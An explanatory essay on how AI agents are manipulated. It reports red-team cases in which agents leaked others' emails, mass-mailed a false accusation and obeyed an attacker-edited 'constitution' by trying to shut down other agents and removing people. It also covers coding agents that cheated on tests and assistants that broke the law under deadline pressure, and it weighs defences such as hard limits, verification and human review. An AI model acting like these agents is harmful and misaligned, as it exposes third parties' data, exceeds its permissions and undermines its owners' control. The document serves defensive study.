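An agent that gives in to a false emergency may send an email or delete a file, while a chatbot produces only text. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break six agents on a private chat server. Each agent had an owner, a memory that lasted between conversations, an email account and the ability to run commands on its own machine. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

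One researcher complained to Ash, an agent he didn't own, that it had lost his message, accused it of violating his privacy, and said that time was running out. He then asked for a list of recent emails to help sort things out. Ash sent him 124 records, mostly of other people's correspondence, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a Social Security number but gave the email that contained it, along with bank details, to a man who said he had a deadline.

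Appeals to guilt also worked on Ash, which had published the names of six researchers without asking them. One of them objected and rejected each remedy Ash offered, so Ash offered larger ones. It removed the names from its memory files, showed him what it had deleted, and agreed to leave the server. It offered to erase its full memory file but then refused, and it also refused to show him the file. The owner ended the episode with one message, telling Ash that the server was Ash's and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone.

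The closest case to a mugging involved an invented emergency. A researcher posing as Ash's owner told the agent that a named person was trying to harm him and all Jews, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its entire contact list within minutes. The test doesn't separate the effect of the emergency from that of the false identity, since an agent might send any message its owner asked it to.

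The same agents resisted other attempts. Ash wouldn't forge the sender's address on an email, even when the researcher said it was a harmless exercise. Jarvis wouldn't alter stored emails to "correct" a bank account number. More than 14 attempts failed to convince another agent that its safety restrictions no longer applied. Shapira and colleagues observe that the agents mostly refused requests that looked suspicious and granted those that looked routine. A person who understood this would describe a terrible emergency and then ask for something routine, such as a list.

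These are single cases, and Shapira and colleagues do not estimate how often such attacks succeed. They also ignored the security advice for the agents' software, OpenClaw, whose developers warn against letting strangers talk to an agent. Still, the cases show what makes an agent easier to manipulate than a chatbot.

Agents can be manipulated partly because they read text from many sources. A language model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's email and the contents of a web page as one stream of tokens, with no reliable mark of who wrote what. In one case, a researcher persuaded an agent named Ash to help write a "constitution" for the server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time. After he added instructions to it, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the server.

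Agents also give an attacker many chances. Ash at first refused to follow the altered document about half the time, but the researcher read its objections and reworded the instructions until it complied in every case. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 500 attempts succeeds with probability

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%.

An attacker who learns from each refusal needs fewer attempts. An agent that becomes suspicious during one attempt also doesn't always stay suspicious in the next. When a researcher changed his display name to the owner's, Ash recognized him in a channel where they had already spoken, but believed he was the owner when he opened a new channel.

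The software around a model can repeat an attacker's request automatically. In the shock experiment, models often ignored the required answer format when they refused. The program treated such a refusal as an error and sent the request again, and the model might then press the button. Pihlakas and Dagohoy also found that models gave in more readily when the program deleted their earlier comments from the record to save space, as many agent systems do. A model that had objected while giving the fifth shock would see at the sixth only that it had pressed the button.

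### Limits that an argument can't lift

Developers have tried to deal with such pressure in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's current document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is the company's final authority on how its Claude models should behave and is central to their training, though Anthropic admits that Claude may not always live up to it.

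Anthropic generally prefers to explain its reasons and rely on the model's judgment, but it keeps a few "hard constraints" for especially dangerous behavior. *Claude's New Constitution*, an article for software engineers, says Claude should keep to its core principles no matter how strong an argument for breaking them seems. For less extreme requests, the January 2026 constitution recommends that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best policy for the whole group. It also advises Claude to be skeptical of appeals to urgency or special authority when it works as an agent.

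OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as a formal framework for model behavior. It ranks instructions by source. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, gives the order as platform (OpenAI itself), developer, user, default guidelines and, last, untrusted text. Under that version, a lower-ranked message can't change how the model interprets a higher-ranked rule. One example is a message claiming that thousands of people will die unless the model complies. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August update clarifying how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

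Like a probability threshold, these fixed limits let an agent ignore an enormous claimed payoff, but they depend on what the agent would have to do rather than on how probable the outcome is. If a limit forbids helping anyone to make a biological weapon, the agent refuses a stranger who says that a city will die without such help, whether the chance that he is telling the truth is 10^-20 or 50%.

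Fixed limits suit language models, which are poor at putting a number on a stranger's claim but can often tell what a request would have them do. They share a weakness with thresholds, which is that someone can divide a forbidden act into steps that each look harmless. The Wharton results on commitment suggest that a model is much more likely to grant a request after granting an easier, related one. Fixed limits also cover far fewer choices than thresholds, which apply to every decision. A ban on helping with weapons, for example, would not have stopped Ash from sending out 124 email records.

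For everyday decisions, developers have to rely on instructions and training, and the evidence on instructions is mixed. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), researchers gave coding agents a specification and a test that contradicted it, and told them that their work would be accepted when all tests passed. Five of the seven models cheated in 88% of the original runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying which goal came first, none cheated in 280 runs, and pressure made no difference. But when Okamoto and colleagues told the purchasing assistants to obey the law whatever the user asked, only Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to full compliance under a deadline. The other eleven models reached at most 45%, and three of them stayed at zero.

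The coding agents faced an ambiguity in their instructions, which one sentence could resolve. The purchasing assistants had a clear rule, and a user then gave them a reason to make an exception. An appeal to high stakes is also a reason to make an exception, so the purchasing assistants' result, though less encouraging, is the better guide to how a written rule would hold up against such an appeal.

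Critics doubt that explaining a limit makes it stronger. The ITPro article *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* objects that hoping for Claude's agreement seems to invite a debate with it. The objection has some force, because a model that expects reasons may look for cases where they don't apply. But a model that knows why a limit exists can more easily recognize a disguised attempt to cross it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* relays a different worry, that a model with long-term goals could decide to undermine human oversight for the greater good, despite its hard constraints. In that case, the claim of enormous stakes would come from the model itself rather than from someone trying to manipulate it.

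Under the January text of the constitution, some tasks are still so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million means harm. It is consistent to count that chance and ignore the mugger's, because if 100 million people send a request, one in a million of them is 100 real people, whereas the mugger's magic powers don't become any more likely if 100 million people claim to have them. Ordinary emergencies are like misuse in this respect, since some of the people in a group that large who ask for urgent help will need it.

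### When the emergency is real

An agent that firmly resists manipulation will sometimes turn away a person who is telling the truth. Shapira and colleagues describe a researcher who emailed the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, said that he was their real owner, and warned that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe him, but they checked his claim by asking the account that he said the impostor controlled. He offered a photograph and answers to personal questions as proof, and they rejected those too. Doug said that accepting them would let the stranger decide what counted as proof. That is sensible, but an owner who really had lost his accounts would have had no way to regain the agents' trust, and they would have kept obeying the impostor.

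How firm an agent should be depends on how common real emergencies are and on what each mistake costs. If a fraction f of the emergency messages it receives are true, complying is better than refusing when

f × (cost of ignoring a real emergency) > (1 − f) × (cost of obeying a false one).

If one message in 1,000 is true, ignoring a real emergency must be at least 999 times as costly as obeying a false one. For a request to release medical records, that may not hold. It easily holds for giving someone the number of an ambulance service, since a false request for the number costs almost nothing. (The fraction f isn't fixed, because an agent known to comply will attract more liars, just as one that pays muggers will attract more muggers.)

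An agent can take simple precautions by acting on the harmless part of a request and refusing the rest, as a model in the number-picking test could have said 100 without granting anything else. TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness* reports that Anthropic tells Claude always to refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if it can say nothing more. If a user invented a dying relative to get a dangerous recipe, Claude would refuse to give the recipe but would still provide an emergency number.

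A precaution that is easy to take can still do harm. Ash emailed its contacts to warn them about the invented threat. Such a warning is easy to send and might save someone, but because the threat was false, it spread a damaging accusation against a named person. An agent would be safer taking a precaution it can undo, such as pausing a payment or telling its owner privately.

Verification makes the choice easier. Suppose that 90% of true messages would pass some check, such as a call to a known number, and only 1% of false ones would. Of 1,000 messages with one real emergency among them, about 10 false ones would pass, and the real one would have a 90% chance of passing. Acting on a message that passes is then justified if ignoring a real emergency is more than about 11 times as bad as obeying a false one, compared with 999 times without the check. However, one real emergency in ten would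 fail the check.

Agents that control equipment can often check claims themselves. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated habitat with a crew, then sent them false messages saying that they were no longer responsible for the crew, for instance because the situation was a rehearsal. Here the attacker claimed that nothing was at stake. The habitat's instruments remained accurate throughout, so an agent that believed the rehearsal story was ignoring evidence against it. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5, wrote that it didn't need to know whether the crew was real, because "the board reads the same either way."

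The paper proposes that the burden of proof should fall on the claim that the people don't matter, and that an agent's doubts shouldn't be enough to cancel its duty. An agent could apply the same standard when someone says that thousands will die unless it breaks a rule. In both cases, acting on an unverified message would mean dropping an existing protection. The standard is harder to apply in an ordinary conversation, because a chatbot has no instruments for checking on a patient in another city.

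When an agent can't check a claim, it can ask a person. Okamoto and colleagues recommend sending rushed purchases to human reviewers, because no instruction they tried protected most of the models from deadline pressure. But review takes time, which a real emergency may not allow, and an attacker can overwhelm the reviewers with false alarms. At five minutes each, 1,000 false alarms take about 83 hours to review, and a real one may have to wait behind them.

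A simpler safeguard is to ask the model to double-check its choice, which could remove some cases before they reach anyone. When Okamoto and colleagues tried this with the purchasing assistants, most of the models kept a lawful choice at least 80% of the time and often corrected an unlawful one. GLM 4.7 Flash tended to do the opposite, so a company would have to test its own model before relying on this safeguard.
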